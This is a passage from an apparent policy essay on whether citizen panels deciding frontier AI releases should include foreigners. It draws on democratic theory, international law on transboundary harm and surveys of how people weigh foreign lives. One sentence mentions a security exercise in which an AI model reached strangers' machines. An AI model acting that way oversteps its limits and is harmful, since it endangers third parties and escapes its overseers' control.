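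Goodin has tried to show that this principle also covers nearly everyone, because states now outlaw some conduct, such as terrorism and drug trafficking, wherever it happens. The host country would presumably prosecute a Kenyan who hacked the developer to prevent the release, so its law already applies to her. Miller answers that a law subjects people in the relevant sense only if it shapes their lives, by protecting some of their options and closing off others. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, is stricter and requires democratic justification only for people who are under a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

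Miller seems right about the hacking law, which makes no difference to how almost any Kenyan lives. The all-subjected principle is also a plausible account of who should make the laws people have to obey. But a dangerous release harms people without requiring their obedience, and it would be strange if that weakened their claim to a say.

### Bounded peoples

Miller argues that theorists have focused too much on who takes part. A democracy also has to settle where its decisions apply and which issues it may decide. Oxford City Council runs rubbish collection but not health services, and this does not make it undemocratic.

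Miller decides where the boundaries should go by asking what a democracy needs to work well. It needs political equality, which for him includes an equal opportunity to influence decisions. The losing side in a single vote usually has no influence on the result, so equality requires a stable group that makes many decisions together, with each member on the winning side some of the time. The members' interests also have to overlap, or the same majority will keep winning. A democracy also needs solidarity, because people obey laws they dislike more readily when they trust others to do the same. Existing states often meet these conditions. The all-affected principle seems to require a new group for each decision, and such a group would have trouble meeting them.

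For a national panel, this probably means 100 residents and no foreigners. But Miller would consider merging two countries, or moving the decision to a higher level, if their interests were so entangled that each one's decisions seriously affected the other. He also thinks that states can make legitimate rules by negotiating with each other, without direct democratic control. A release that endangers every country looks like a good candidate for such rules. His defence of bounded peoples may therefore justify keeping foreigners off the panel, but it may also imply that the panel has no authority to approve the model.

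In a negotiation, Kenya's influence would depend on its bargaining power, and it has little to threaten or offer a country with a leading AI industry. Miller's conditions also matter less for a panel than for a state, because a panel's members do not need to sustain a legal system together for generations and can study one release without sharing a national identity. But a permanent world panel would make the host country a small minority in every decision about its own industry, which is the sort of inequality Miller wants to avoid.

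### Seats in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equal power with power proportional to people's stakes in a decision. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well her life goes, which may differ from how strongly she feels about it. On their account, equal votes make sense in a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes. They would give some power to anyone with even a small stake, wherever she lives, and no vote to anyone without one.

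*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example that shows the appeal of weighting votes by stakes. Three people vote on three proposals. Each person has a very large stake in a different proposal, which she supports, and a very small stake in the other two, which she opposes. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes count equally, but all three pass if votes are weighted by stakes, and each person gets what matters most to her.

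Brighouse and Fleurbaey also offer a theorem on weighted voting. For two options, x and y, let I(x) measure how well a person's life goes under x. Her vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a concave function, so that a given gain counts for more if she is badly off. Everyone votes for the option that is better for her. The weighted votes for x then equal the total gains from choosing x, measured by f, and those for y equal the total losses, so the option with the higher sum of f(I) always wins. For example, suppose that, measured by f, two people would each gain 3 units from a proposal and a third would lose 10. The proposal would pass by two to one with equal votes but fail by 10 to 6 with weighted votes.

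Suppose first that only survival counts in the case of the model. Everyone faces the same one-in-a-million risk, so everyone has the same stake. A country with 4% of humanity therefore gets 4 seats in 100, as it would in a worldwide lottery.

If jobs and profits count too, residents have more at stake than foreigners. When a resident's stake is k times a foreigner's, the host country gets 100 × 4k / (4k + 96) = 100k / (k + 24) seats. Finding k requires comparing money with a risk of death. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of dying counts as much as $10, which values a life at $10 million.

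| What counts | Resident's stake relative to a foreigner's | Host country's seats in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 1 to 1 | 4 |
| Survival, and $10 gained by each resident | 2 to 1 | 8 |
| Survival, and $230 gained by each resident | 24 to 1 | 50 |
| Survival, $230 gained by each resident and $10 by each foreigner | 12 to 1 | 33 |
| Survival, and $990 gained by each resident | 100 to 1 | 81 |
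| Survival at 100 times the risk, and $230 gained by each resident | 1.23 to 1 | 5 |

In a country of 340 million people, $230 each comes to about $78 billion. Gains of that size would give the host country half the seats. If the panel required a two-thirds majority, residents voting together would need 67 seats to approve the release on their own, so each resident's stake would have to be about 49 times a foreigner's.

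The last row shows how much the host country's share depends on the estimate of the danger. An evaluator who thinks the risk is 100 times higher than another does would give the host country 5 seats instead of 50. The panel was supposed to weigh that disagreement, but somebody would have to settle it before the seats could be allocated.

How lives are valued matters just as much. Pricing safety by what people can afford might make the same risk count as $10 for a resident and $1 for a foreigner. The host country would then get 29 seats for survival alone because it is rich. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reject this because they measure stakes by human flourishing, not in narrow financial terms. They would also allow extra weight for people who are worse off. If a foreigner's survival counted double for that reason, the host country would get 2 seats.

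Angell and Huseby think that votes should reflect how much a decision affects people and should not be a tool for social justice. They acknowledge the worry that the rich will gain votes through their investments, but reply that a large financial stake is not necessarily a strong interest and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. Goodin and Tanasoca, whose proposal they reject, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. A shareholder who used more of her votes on this release would then have fewer for other decisions.

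The table also assumes that a person's stake is the sum of her gains and her risks. The theorem instead uses the net difference between her life with the release and her life without it, so gains and risks offset each other. A resident who gains $10 and bears a risk worth $10 would then have no stake, and the host country would get no seats. With a gain of $230, her net stake would be $220, 22 times a foreigner's, and the host country would get 48 seats.

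Profits are also a doubtful basis for a seat. A factory owner may gain more than anyone else from dumping waste in a river, but this hardly entitles him to extra votes on whether he may do it. Miller similarly denies a say to people with "sinister interests", meaning interests opposed to those of most of the group they want to join. Lost jobs are harder to dismiss, because the people who lose them may have done nothing to create the danger. Counting only survival seems most defensible for a catastrophic risk. If the risk is large, the choice makes little difference, because the survival stake is much bigger than the money and the host country gets 4 or 5 seats either way.

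### A principle with no institution behind it

Nobody could put a 4-to-96 panel in charge of a release today. Abizadeh concedes that no global institutions exist in which citizens and foreigners could settle such matters together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that their rule "cries out for the establishment of some kind of world government". Advisory assemblies have included members from around the world, but none had the power to stop a developer.

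The host country would also have to agree to give up control. Its residents would hold 4 seats instead of 100, and people who have a vote rarely want to dilute it. Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were slow to share it with the workers who had hoped for their help.

None of this proves the principle wrong. A critic in 1832 could have correctly called votes for all British adults unrealistic, since they were almost a century away. Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that even the Reform Acts came very late in Britain's move towards democracy, so we shouldn't expect global democracy to begin with a worldwide franchise. But the host country has to decide about the model now. For that purpose, Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the all-affected principle, as a warning that a decision threatens people's important interests while giving them no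 influence over it. The remedy might be a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-makers to study the effects abroad, without a vote for everyone.

Goodin falls back on international law, under which states would compensate the foreigners whose interests they damage. This could work for a fishing quota, but for the model it would work only if the failure were small. If a failure killed 8.3 million people, those with the strongest claim to compensation would be dead, and at $10 million a life the total would come to $83 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

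## What international law requires when a risk crosses a border

Compensation comes after damage, but international law also has rules that apply earlier, while the host country is still deciding. States have a duty of due diligence, which means they must make a serious effort to prevent activities within their borders from causing significant harm in other states (transboundary harm). A state that took proper care has met this duty even if harm follows, and it can do so without the agreement of the states at risk.

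### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the US border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to let three arbitrators settle the dispute. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains their two awards. In 1938 they ordered Canada to pay $78,000 for damage since 1932. Under the 1941 award, as UNEP, the UN's environment agency, summarises it, no state may let fumes from its territory injure another state's territory or people if the injury is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The arbitrators held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned it. They limited its emissions and required payment for any further damage.

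The smelter kept operating. Farmers in Washington State got no power to close it. They were not parties to the case, because the US government had brought the claim on their behalf.

A later dispute concerned a large pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify a joint commission and negotiate first. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, found that Uruguay had broken the treaty by authorising the work too early. But Argentina could not prove that the mill had harmed the river, and the judges voted 11–3 to let it keep running, according to Environmental Protection's *ICJ* (2010). The court's only remedy for this breach of procedure was to declare that it had occurred. The court also held that Uruguay was free to build once the time for negotiation had run out.

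The judgment mattered beyond the two countries because the court recognised environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law, as the subtitle of *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) states. A state has to study a project that may do serious damage across a border, even if no treaty requires it.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty of prevention extends to the global climate, even though every state contributes to the harm and each one's share may be hard to work out. Some governments had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes from a smelter. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm, but they do not have to succeed. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care they owe, and the court called the standard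 for the climate "stringent". Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but it carries great weight as a statement of existing law.

Frontier AI would be an easier case in one respect. Only a few countries host the leading developers, so a court would have less trouble deciding whose activity created the risk.

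### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give the most detailed account of what a careful state should do. The commission is a UN body of legal experts who write down existing law and propose new law, and the articles contain some of each. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and no treaty has followed (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The articles therefore don't bind any state by themselves, but some of their contents bind every state as custom, which is a practice that states generally follow and accept as law.

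| Step | What the host country should do | Is it binding as custom? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad or minimise the risk | Yes, at least for harm to the environment |
| Authorisation | Require official permission before the activity starts | Probably, as part of due diligence |
| Assessment | Study the possible harm abroad before deciding | Yes, but each state decides what the study covers |
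| Notification | Send the findings to the states at risk and wait up to six months for a reply | Yes, if the study confirms a serious risk, but the six months are only a proposal |
| Consultation | Look for an acceptable solution in good faith | Yes, on the same condition |
| Informing the public | Tell the people at risk, including those abroad, and find out their views | Doubtful, though some treaties require it |
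| Non-discrimination | Give people abroad the same access to courts and other procedures as residents | Doubtful, though some treaties require it |

The court's decisions are the main evidence for the middle rows. McIntyre explains in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the pulp mill judgment tied notification to due diligence. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court held that a state must notify and consult the states concerned if its assessment confirms a serious risk. A duty to involve the public has much less support. In the pulp mill case, Argentina argued that Uruguay should have consulted the people living near the mill, but the court found no such duty in the instruments Argentina relied on.

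An unlikely catastrophe can trigger all these steps. The articles define risk by both probability and severity, and include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8.3 million people should easily qualify. But the articles give no figure, and if a second evaluator puts the chance at one in a million, expected deaths fall from 8,300 to about eight. A government that wanted to skip the procedure could then argue that the risk was too small to count. Its own opinion would not be enough, because the International Law Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known.

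The commission also decided against giving the states at risk a veto. It reasoned that the activities are lawful and usually important to the host country's economy. It also cited an arbitration between France and Spain over the waters of Lake Lanoux, in which the tribunal had warned that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. If consultations fail, the host country may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account.

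### Hinkley Point C

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, turns several of these steps into firm obligations for its members, most of which are European. A country that plans a nuclear power station must notify any country that the station is likely to affect seriously. It must also give the public there an opportunity to take part equivalent to its own public's.

In 2013 the UK approved a new nuclear plant, Hinkley Point C, on the Somerset coast. It had not notified Ireland, although the plant was 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to the industry news site Energy Voice. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, complained that the UK never consulted the Irish public. The committee that oversees the treaty reported a "profound suspicion of non-compliance" and said the UK should have notified any country that an accident might affect, however unlikely the accident was. According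 to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016), the committee concluded that the UK had failed to meet its obligations. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that the UN body behind the treaty later suggested that the UK consider refraining from further work on the site.

A second committee reached a similar view about the German public under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes the committee as requiring authorities to consider how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". The government replied that it was confident the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country's environment.

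The treaty's members met in June 2017 and did not endorse the first committee's recommendations on Hinkley. The following month the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, still denying any breach, but it sent a link to a summary of the plant's environmental assessment and invited comments. The invitation came more than four years after the approval Germany might have wanted to influence, and construction continued.

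Both committees rejected the idea that a state can ignore people abroad because an accident is unlikely. A government that hosts a frontier developer would be tempted to reason the same way. But Hinkley also suggests that the right to be heard does little good when nobody enforces it on time. The convention also would not bind the two countries with the largest AI industries, since the United States signed but never ratified it and China is not a party.

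### A release that a panel approves

Suppose the host country follows the 2001 articles in full before its panel votes on the model. The commission lets states choose the form of authorisation, so a vote by 150 residents chosen by lottery is as acceptable as a minister's signature.

The assessment must come first and cover damage abroad, including what would happen to a hospital in Nairobi that lost its computers. The developer may write it, but the commission expects the state to appoint an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The panel should therefore not have to rely on the developer's report alone.

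The host country then notifies nearly 200 other states. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, which could cover much of the information about a frontier model. It should still describe the general risk and the kind and extent of harm each state might suffer. Then it waits up to six months for replies. In the earlier example, a rival abroad released a comparable model four months after the panel's refusal, so a developer with a four-month lead would lose it during a six-month wait. A government worried about this could note that customary law does not fix the period at six months.

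Consultation is awkward to combine with a binding panel. If the panel votes before the talks with Kenya finish, the talks become a formality, which the commission says they must not be. If it votes afterwards, ministers cannot promise Kenya anything in the talks, because the panel may reject what they agree. The host country could let ministers settle conditions, such as a staged release or money for backup systems, and then ask the panel to accept or refuse the whole package. The panel should also receive written comments and testimony from Kenyans. Kenyans can comment only if they know about the release, and the commission allows the host country to inform them through Kenya's government if it cannot reach them directly.

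Non-discrimination would help the patients in Nairobi only as much as the host country's law already helps its residents. If residents can challenge the approval in court, Kenyans should be able to as well, though they may have to pay a deposit towards costs. Reserving the panel's seats for residents would probably not count as discrimination. Someone might argue that the panel is itself a procedure for seeking protection, but the article concerns access to remedies, and a seat on the panel is a share in the decision.

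The panel's vote may settle whether the release is lawful under domestic law, but internationally it is one way for the host country to give its permission and has little other effect. If a statute gives the panel the final word, the panel's decision counts as the state's own, so the government cannot disclaim responsibility by saying that citizens decided. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy. It argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend its laws when they were inadequate.

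A panel can still help the host country show that it took care, provided its members studied the harm abroad and heard from people there. A panel that considered only jobs and medicines at home would be poor evidence of care. If the panel refuses, that fulfils the duty of prevention for this model, and a government that overrode the refusal would struggle to show that it took care. But only Kenya can waive Kenya's rights, much as only people abroad, or institutions they have authorised, can give moral consent.

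### Whether these duties reach AI

This section has so far assumed that the articles apply to an AI release, but that is uncertain. They cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The commission adopted this limit mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, but it also required the activity to have a physical quality that leads to the harm. A nuclear reactor clearly has this quality. It is less clear whether an AI release does, because a developer releases a model by publishing files or answering requests over a network, and the harm starts with computer instructions even if patients die as a result.

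In the commission's example of a weapons depot, the articles cover an accidental explosion because the contents are inherently dangerous, but they do not cover the later use of the weapons in a war. By analogy, the articles are more likely to cover a model that disables hospitals by itself than one that helps a terrorist design a disease.

The host country would owe less if lawyers treated AI as a cyber matter. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, finds no consensus on how due diligence applies to cyber operations. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of international law in cyberspace, which recognises a narrower duty than environmental law does. Under the manual, a state need not prevent harmful operations in advance or even monitor for them. It has to act only when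 it knows or should have known of one and the harm is serious. In UN discussions, governments have treated even this narrower duty as a voluntary norm.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) avoids the problem of physical consequences by starting from the right to life. States must protect life from threats of any origin, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. The paper concludes that the duty also covers an AI system that nobody controls. To extend it to people abroad, the paper relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage outside its territory from activities within it. The paper says this clearly extends to AI, but other courts are more cautious. In 2024 the European court refused to hear a climate case that young people in Portugal brought against other European countries,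 because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

*Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) also uses due diligence as a framework for managing AI risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) addresses the separate question of liability for cross-border AI harm. The law may become clearer, because the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. In her first report, in April 2026, its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*.

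An older case gives the patients in Nairobi some basis for claiming a warning even now. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned them, and based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity" rather than on any environmental rule. A host country that knows a model may kill people abroad would seem to owe them at least a warning too. It could hardly claim that it did not know, since its experts would have spent several weekends explaining the danger to a panel of 150 residents.

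### What other states can do for themselves

Under the 2001 articles, a state that learns of a dangerous release from the newspapers does not have to wait to be notified. It can send the host country a documented explanation of its fears and ask for the assessment. If the host country sees no need to notify, it has to give its reasons and, if the other state is still dissatisfied, consult with it. During those talks, the host country should suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. This procedure would be useful to Kenya, but it is not established customary law, and the host country might ignore the request.

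Kenya could then sue only if the host country had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. Either could still be sued under a treaty that sends disputes to the court, but no such treaty deals with frontier AI.

A large market gives a state more power than a lawsuit does. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. It can evaluate a model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk in the EU, require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do all this without permission from the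 provider's home country, and it doesn't have to defer to that country's citizen panel.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would keep it out of products that European hospitals buy. But it would not stop the model from running on servers elsewhere, attacking a European network over the internet, or helping someone on another continent make a disease that spreads to Europe. If a failure killed one person in every thousand worldwide, about 450,000 of the dead would be in the EU, even if no one there could buy the model. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, such as the security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 reached strangers' machines.

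The threat of exclusion from the European market may still help people outside Europe. A developer that wants European customers may make its model safer everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. But a developer that can do without those customers will not need to, and Kenya's market is too small for a similar threat to have much effect.

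## Surveys and experiments on how citizens weigh harm to foreigners

With so little legal or economic leverage, the patients in Nairobi would depend partly on how much the members of another country's panel care about them. We can express this as a foreign weight, which is how much a person counts a harm to someone abroad relative to the same harm at home. The weight is 0 for a member who ignores harm to people abroad and 1 for a member who counts it equally. For a member with a weight of 0.1, ten deaths abroad are as bad as one at home.

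### How the weight changes the acceptable risk

Suppose a release would save 100,000 lives in the host country and none abroad, but has a probability p of killing everyone in the world. With 340 million people at home and 7.96 billion abroad, a member with foreign weight w who compares expected deaths will approve the release only if p is below

100,000 / (340 million + w × 7.96 billion).

| Foreign weight | Highest acceptable risk | Roughly |
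|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.024% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.014% | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.0052% | 1 in 19,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.0023% | 1 in 43,200 |
| 1 | 0.0012% | 1 in 83,000 |

A panel that ignored foreigners would accept about 24 times as much risk as one that counted them equally with citizens. Because foreigners far outnumber citizens, a panel that gave each foreigner just 4.3% of a citizen's weight would accept only half as much risk as one that ignored them.

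The limit at weight 0 is fairly strict only because the failure would kill residents too. If it mostly spared them, their self-interest would not protect anyone else. For example, a failure might kill one person in 1,000 abroad but only one in 10,000 in the host country, where hospitals are better. It would kill 34,000 people in the host country, fewer than the 100,000 the release saves there. A panel that gave foreign deaths a weight of 0 would therefore approve the release even if failure were certain, while a panel that gave them a weight of 1 would refuse it if the chance of failure were above 1.25%.

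The weight a panel gives to foreigners' lives does not affect the highest acceptable risk if the benefit per person is the same everywhere. Saving 100,000 lives at home means saving one resident in 3,400. If the release also saved one in 3,400 people abroad, for a total of about 2.4 million lives worldwide, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 in 3,400 for every panel, because everyone would face the same trade-off.

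Caring about foreigners can also make a panel accept more risk. A model that led to a malaria drug might save 10,000 lives at home and a million abroad. A panel that ignored foreigners would accept up to a 1 in 34,000 risk of killing everyone, while one that counted them equally would accept up to about 1 in 8,200. The weight a panel gives foreigners therefore matters when benefits and risks fall on different people, as they probably would with frontier AI.

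### Giving to strangers abroad

The broadest evidence on how people treat foreigners comes from an online money game with 18,411 participants, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021). Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. Each time, she had ten units of money and could give any number to her partner, who received double what she gave. The partner had the same choice. Some partners came from her own country, some from one of 16 other countries, and some had no stated nationality.

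Participants gave away about 41% of their units on average. They gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 places, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Overall, the difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If the gifts followed a bell curve, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to another partner about 56% of the time. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations in the United States and 0.38 in China, the two countries with the largest AI industries.

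On the scale that Romano and colleagues used, favouritism towards compatriots varied far more within countries (standard deviation 1.25) than between them (0.13). For a panel of 150, random selection would shift the average by about 0.10 (1.25 divided by the square root of 150), nearly as much as the typical difference between countries. On this evidence, it would be hard to argue that a host country's citizens were unusually fair or unfair to foreigners.

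These results do not show how much participants value a foreigner's money relative to their own. Giving away one unit costs the giver one and brings the partner two, so a participant who ignored what her partner might do would give everything if she valued the partner's money at more than half her own, and otherwise nothing. Someone who valued a foreigner's money at 0.51 of her own would therefore behave like someone who valued it at 0.99. Participants also expected compatriots to give more than foreigners, so part of the gap in giving may reflect trust rather than concern.

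The stakes were also low. Ten units represented 25 minutes of average pay, and in most countries the money was hypothetical. Some participants in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and behaved much the same. Romano and colleagues found that participants favoured compatriots rather than trying to hurt foreigners, but they acknowledge that the game is poorly suited to studying harm, since participants could fail to help a foreigner but couldn't take anything from one.

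### Foreign civilians and home soldiers

Researchers have used experiments about war to ask people directly about killing foreigners. The American political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the best-known one in 2015 and summarise it in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. A representative sample of Americans read about a fictional war with Iran. They chose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 US soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent chose the bomb. In a separate group, who read that a conventional air strike would kill the same number of Iranians, 67% preferred the strike to the invasion.

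A respondent who cares only about the number of deaths and chooses to kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 Americans gives an Iranian life at most 0.2 times the weight of an American life. Another version of the story had a higher Iranian toll, and Sagan says 60% of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 soldiers (quoted in Stanford University, 2017). That implies a weight of at most 0.01, although approving of a strike is a weaker commitment than preferring it.

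A later version varied the numbers much more. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults in 2024. Each respondent first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. The table shows their answers, based on counts in the paper's supplement, and the highest foreign weight that each choice implies if only deaths matter.

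| US soldiers expected to die in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Implied weight, at most | Prefer a strike killing 2 million | Implied weight, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 13.8% | – | 14.8% | – |
| 100 | 20.8% | 0.001 | 22.7% | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 0.01 | 24.7% | 0.0005 |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 0.08 | 31.9% | 0.004 |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 0.2 | 35.9% | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 0.4 | 35.9% | 0.02 |

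The answers do not fit a fixed weight for Iranian lives relative to American ones. Killing 100,000 Iranians to save 1,000 Americans and killing two million to save 20,000 both mean killing 100 Iranians for each American saved. If respondents had used a fixed weight, the two options would have been equally popular, but 25.5% chose the first and 35.9% the second. When 100 or 1,000 American soldiers were at risk, multiplying the Iranian deaths by 20 barely changed support. Respondents reacted much more to the number of American deaths than to the number of Iranian deaths.

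Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel little more about a very large number of deaths than about a smaller one. Such numbing could be a serious problem for an AI panel. If evaluators disagreed about whether a failure would kill eight million people or eight billion, the members might respond to both estimates in about the same way. The threshold calculation depends on their accepting only a thousandth as much risk at the higher estimate.

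Still, these experiments probably exaggerate how little Americans care about foreigners in general. In the story, Iran has sunk a US aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors. Some respondents may have wanted revenge, which nobody on an AI panel would have a reason to seek against the patients in Nairobi. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. In a related experiment about a fictional operation in Afghanistan, Americans accepted more accidental deaths among Afghans than among citizens of a neutral country such as India.

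The original experiment's format also pushed people towards violence. Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery repeated the experiment but let respondents say in their own words what the United States should do. According to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*, most rejected both the invasion and the strike on the city, preferring negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Asking people to think about law and ethics beforehand made them much less likely to approve the strike.

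When a version of the survey described by the security website War on the Rocks added a diplomatic deal as a third option, 41.1% of respondents took the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians and the British the least, while the French were about as willing as the Americans. In all four countries, support fell as civilian deaths rose. The strength of respondents' preference for compatriots over foreign civilians helped to explain their answers.

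### What these answers imply for a panel's rules

A vote to approve or refuse a model resembles the forced choice in Sagan and Valentino's experiment. Letting the panel also demand a delay, a limited release or backup systems for foreign hospitals would be closer to Carpenter and Montgomery's open question. Members who care about people abroad but also want the medicines could then protect those people without giving up the medicines.

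The choice of options can also mislead a panel. Later in their survey, Slovic and colleagues showed everyone both strikes side by side. Total support for a nuclear strike rose among respondents who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, because killing 100,000 now looked like the lesser evil. Support barely changed among those who had first seen the smaller strike. A developer could exploit this by presenting a reckless release plan next to the one it wanted. The panel should judge the real proposal against not releasing the model.

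The order of the evidence matters too. In another study by Carpenter and Montgomery, people who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. A panel's organisers might therefore ask its members what they think is owed to people abroad before telling them what the model could do for their own country.

A higher approval threshold gives more power to panel members who care about foreigners. Suppose a release benefits only residents, and members differ only in the weight they give to harm to foreigners. Those with the lowest weights will approve first. If a panel of 150 matched the 2024 respondents who considered the 100,000-death strike, about 75 members would have a weight of 0.4 or less. A simple majority would need only one vote from the other half, but a two-thirds majority would need 25. The survey is too crude to make 0.4 a reliable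 estimate, but a higher threshold would shift power in the same direction with any spread of weights.

### Generosity and risk

People appear much more generous toward foreigners in surveys about sharing money with the rest of the world. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked about a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal cash payment to everyone. People in rich countries tend to pollute more than the world average, so many of them would pay more than they got back. Surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries found strong majority support. In further surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the UK, three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the scheme.

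Fabre and colleagues ran those further surveys partly because politicians rarely discuss such policies, which is odd if most people want them. One possible explanation is that most people rarely think about global inequality, which is what Fabre found in a survey of 12,000 people in eleven rich countries (*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*). The same respondents regarded global inequality as a significant injustice, and majorities in every country accepted nearly all the global policies he tested, one of which would redistribute 5% of the world's income.

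Half of Americans supported the carbon scheme, and half of the Americans in the 2024 survey would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 40,000 soldiers. Many of the same people could have given both answers without contradiction, because supporting aid is different from imposing risk. Someone who supports aid agrees to pay so that others benefit, whereas a panel member who approves a risky model may benefit while others bear the risk. Foreigners can also usually decline aid, but the patients in Nairobi could not decline the risk.

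A person may give foreigners' interests one weight when helping them and another when harming them. Someone who gives nothing to charities abroad might still be horrified at dumping poison in a foreign river. Conversely, a generous person might approve the release of a dangerous AI model because she believes it will cure diseases in poor countries. Her generosity would then make her more willing to risk foreigners' lives without asking them.

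The surveys on redistribution show that many people in rich countries give some weight to foreigners, which counts against assuming a weight of 0. But there is no way to convert support for a carbon payment into a limit on catastrophic risk. The war experiments are closer to the panel's question because they concern deaths that the respondent's own country would cause. However, those deaths are nearly certain, the victims belong to the enemy side, and none of them live in the host country.

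### The 2003 Deliberative Poll

Respondents to all these surveys answered without discussing the question with anyone. Deliberation might change how panel members weigh harm to people abroad. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) describes a Deliberative Poll on Americans' views of the rest of the world. Organisers interviewed a random sample before and after its members deliberated.

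In January 2003, 343 Americans spent a weekend in Philadelphia discussing foreign policy. Their answers moved a long way towards concern for people abroad.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The US should increase foreign aid | 20% | 53% |
| Problems at home should come before world hunger | 53% | 29% |
| Problems at home should come before the global AIDS epidemic | 50% | 20% |
| Disagree that the US would be better off staying home and ignoring problems elsewhere | 63% | 86% |
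| Environmental problems need international agreements | 70% | 87% |

These are very large changes for one weekend, but they may not mean that members came to value foreigners more. Before the event, many greatly overestimated US spending on foreign aid. The proportion who knew that it was less than 1% of the federal budget rose from 19% to 64%, and Brady and colleagues link the increase in support for aid to this discovery. Someone who thinks aid takes a fifth of the budget might want less of it, then want more after learning the true figure, without valuing foreigners any more than before.

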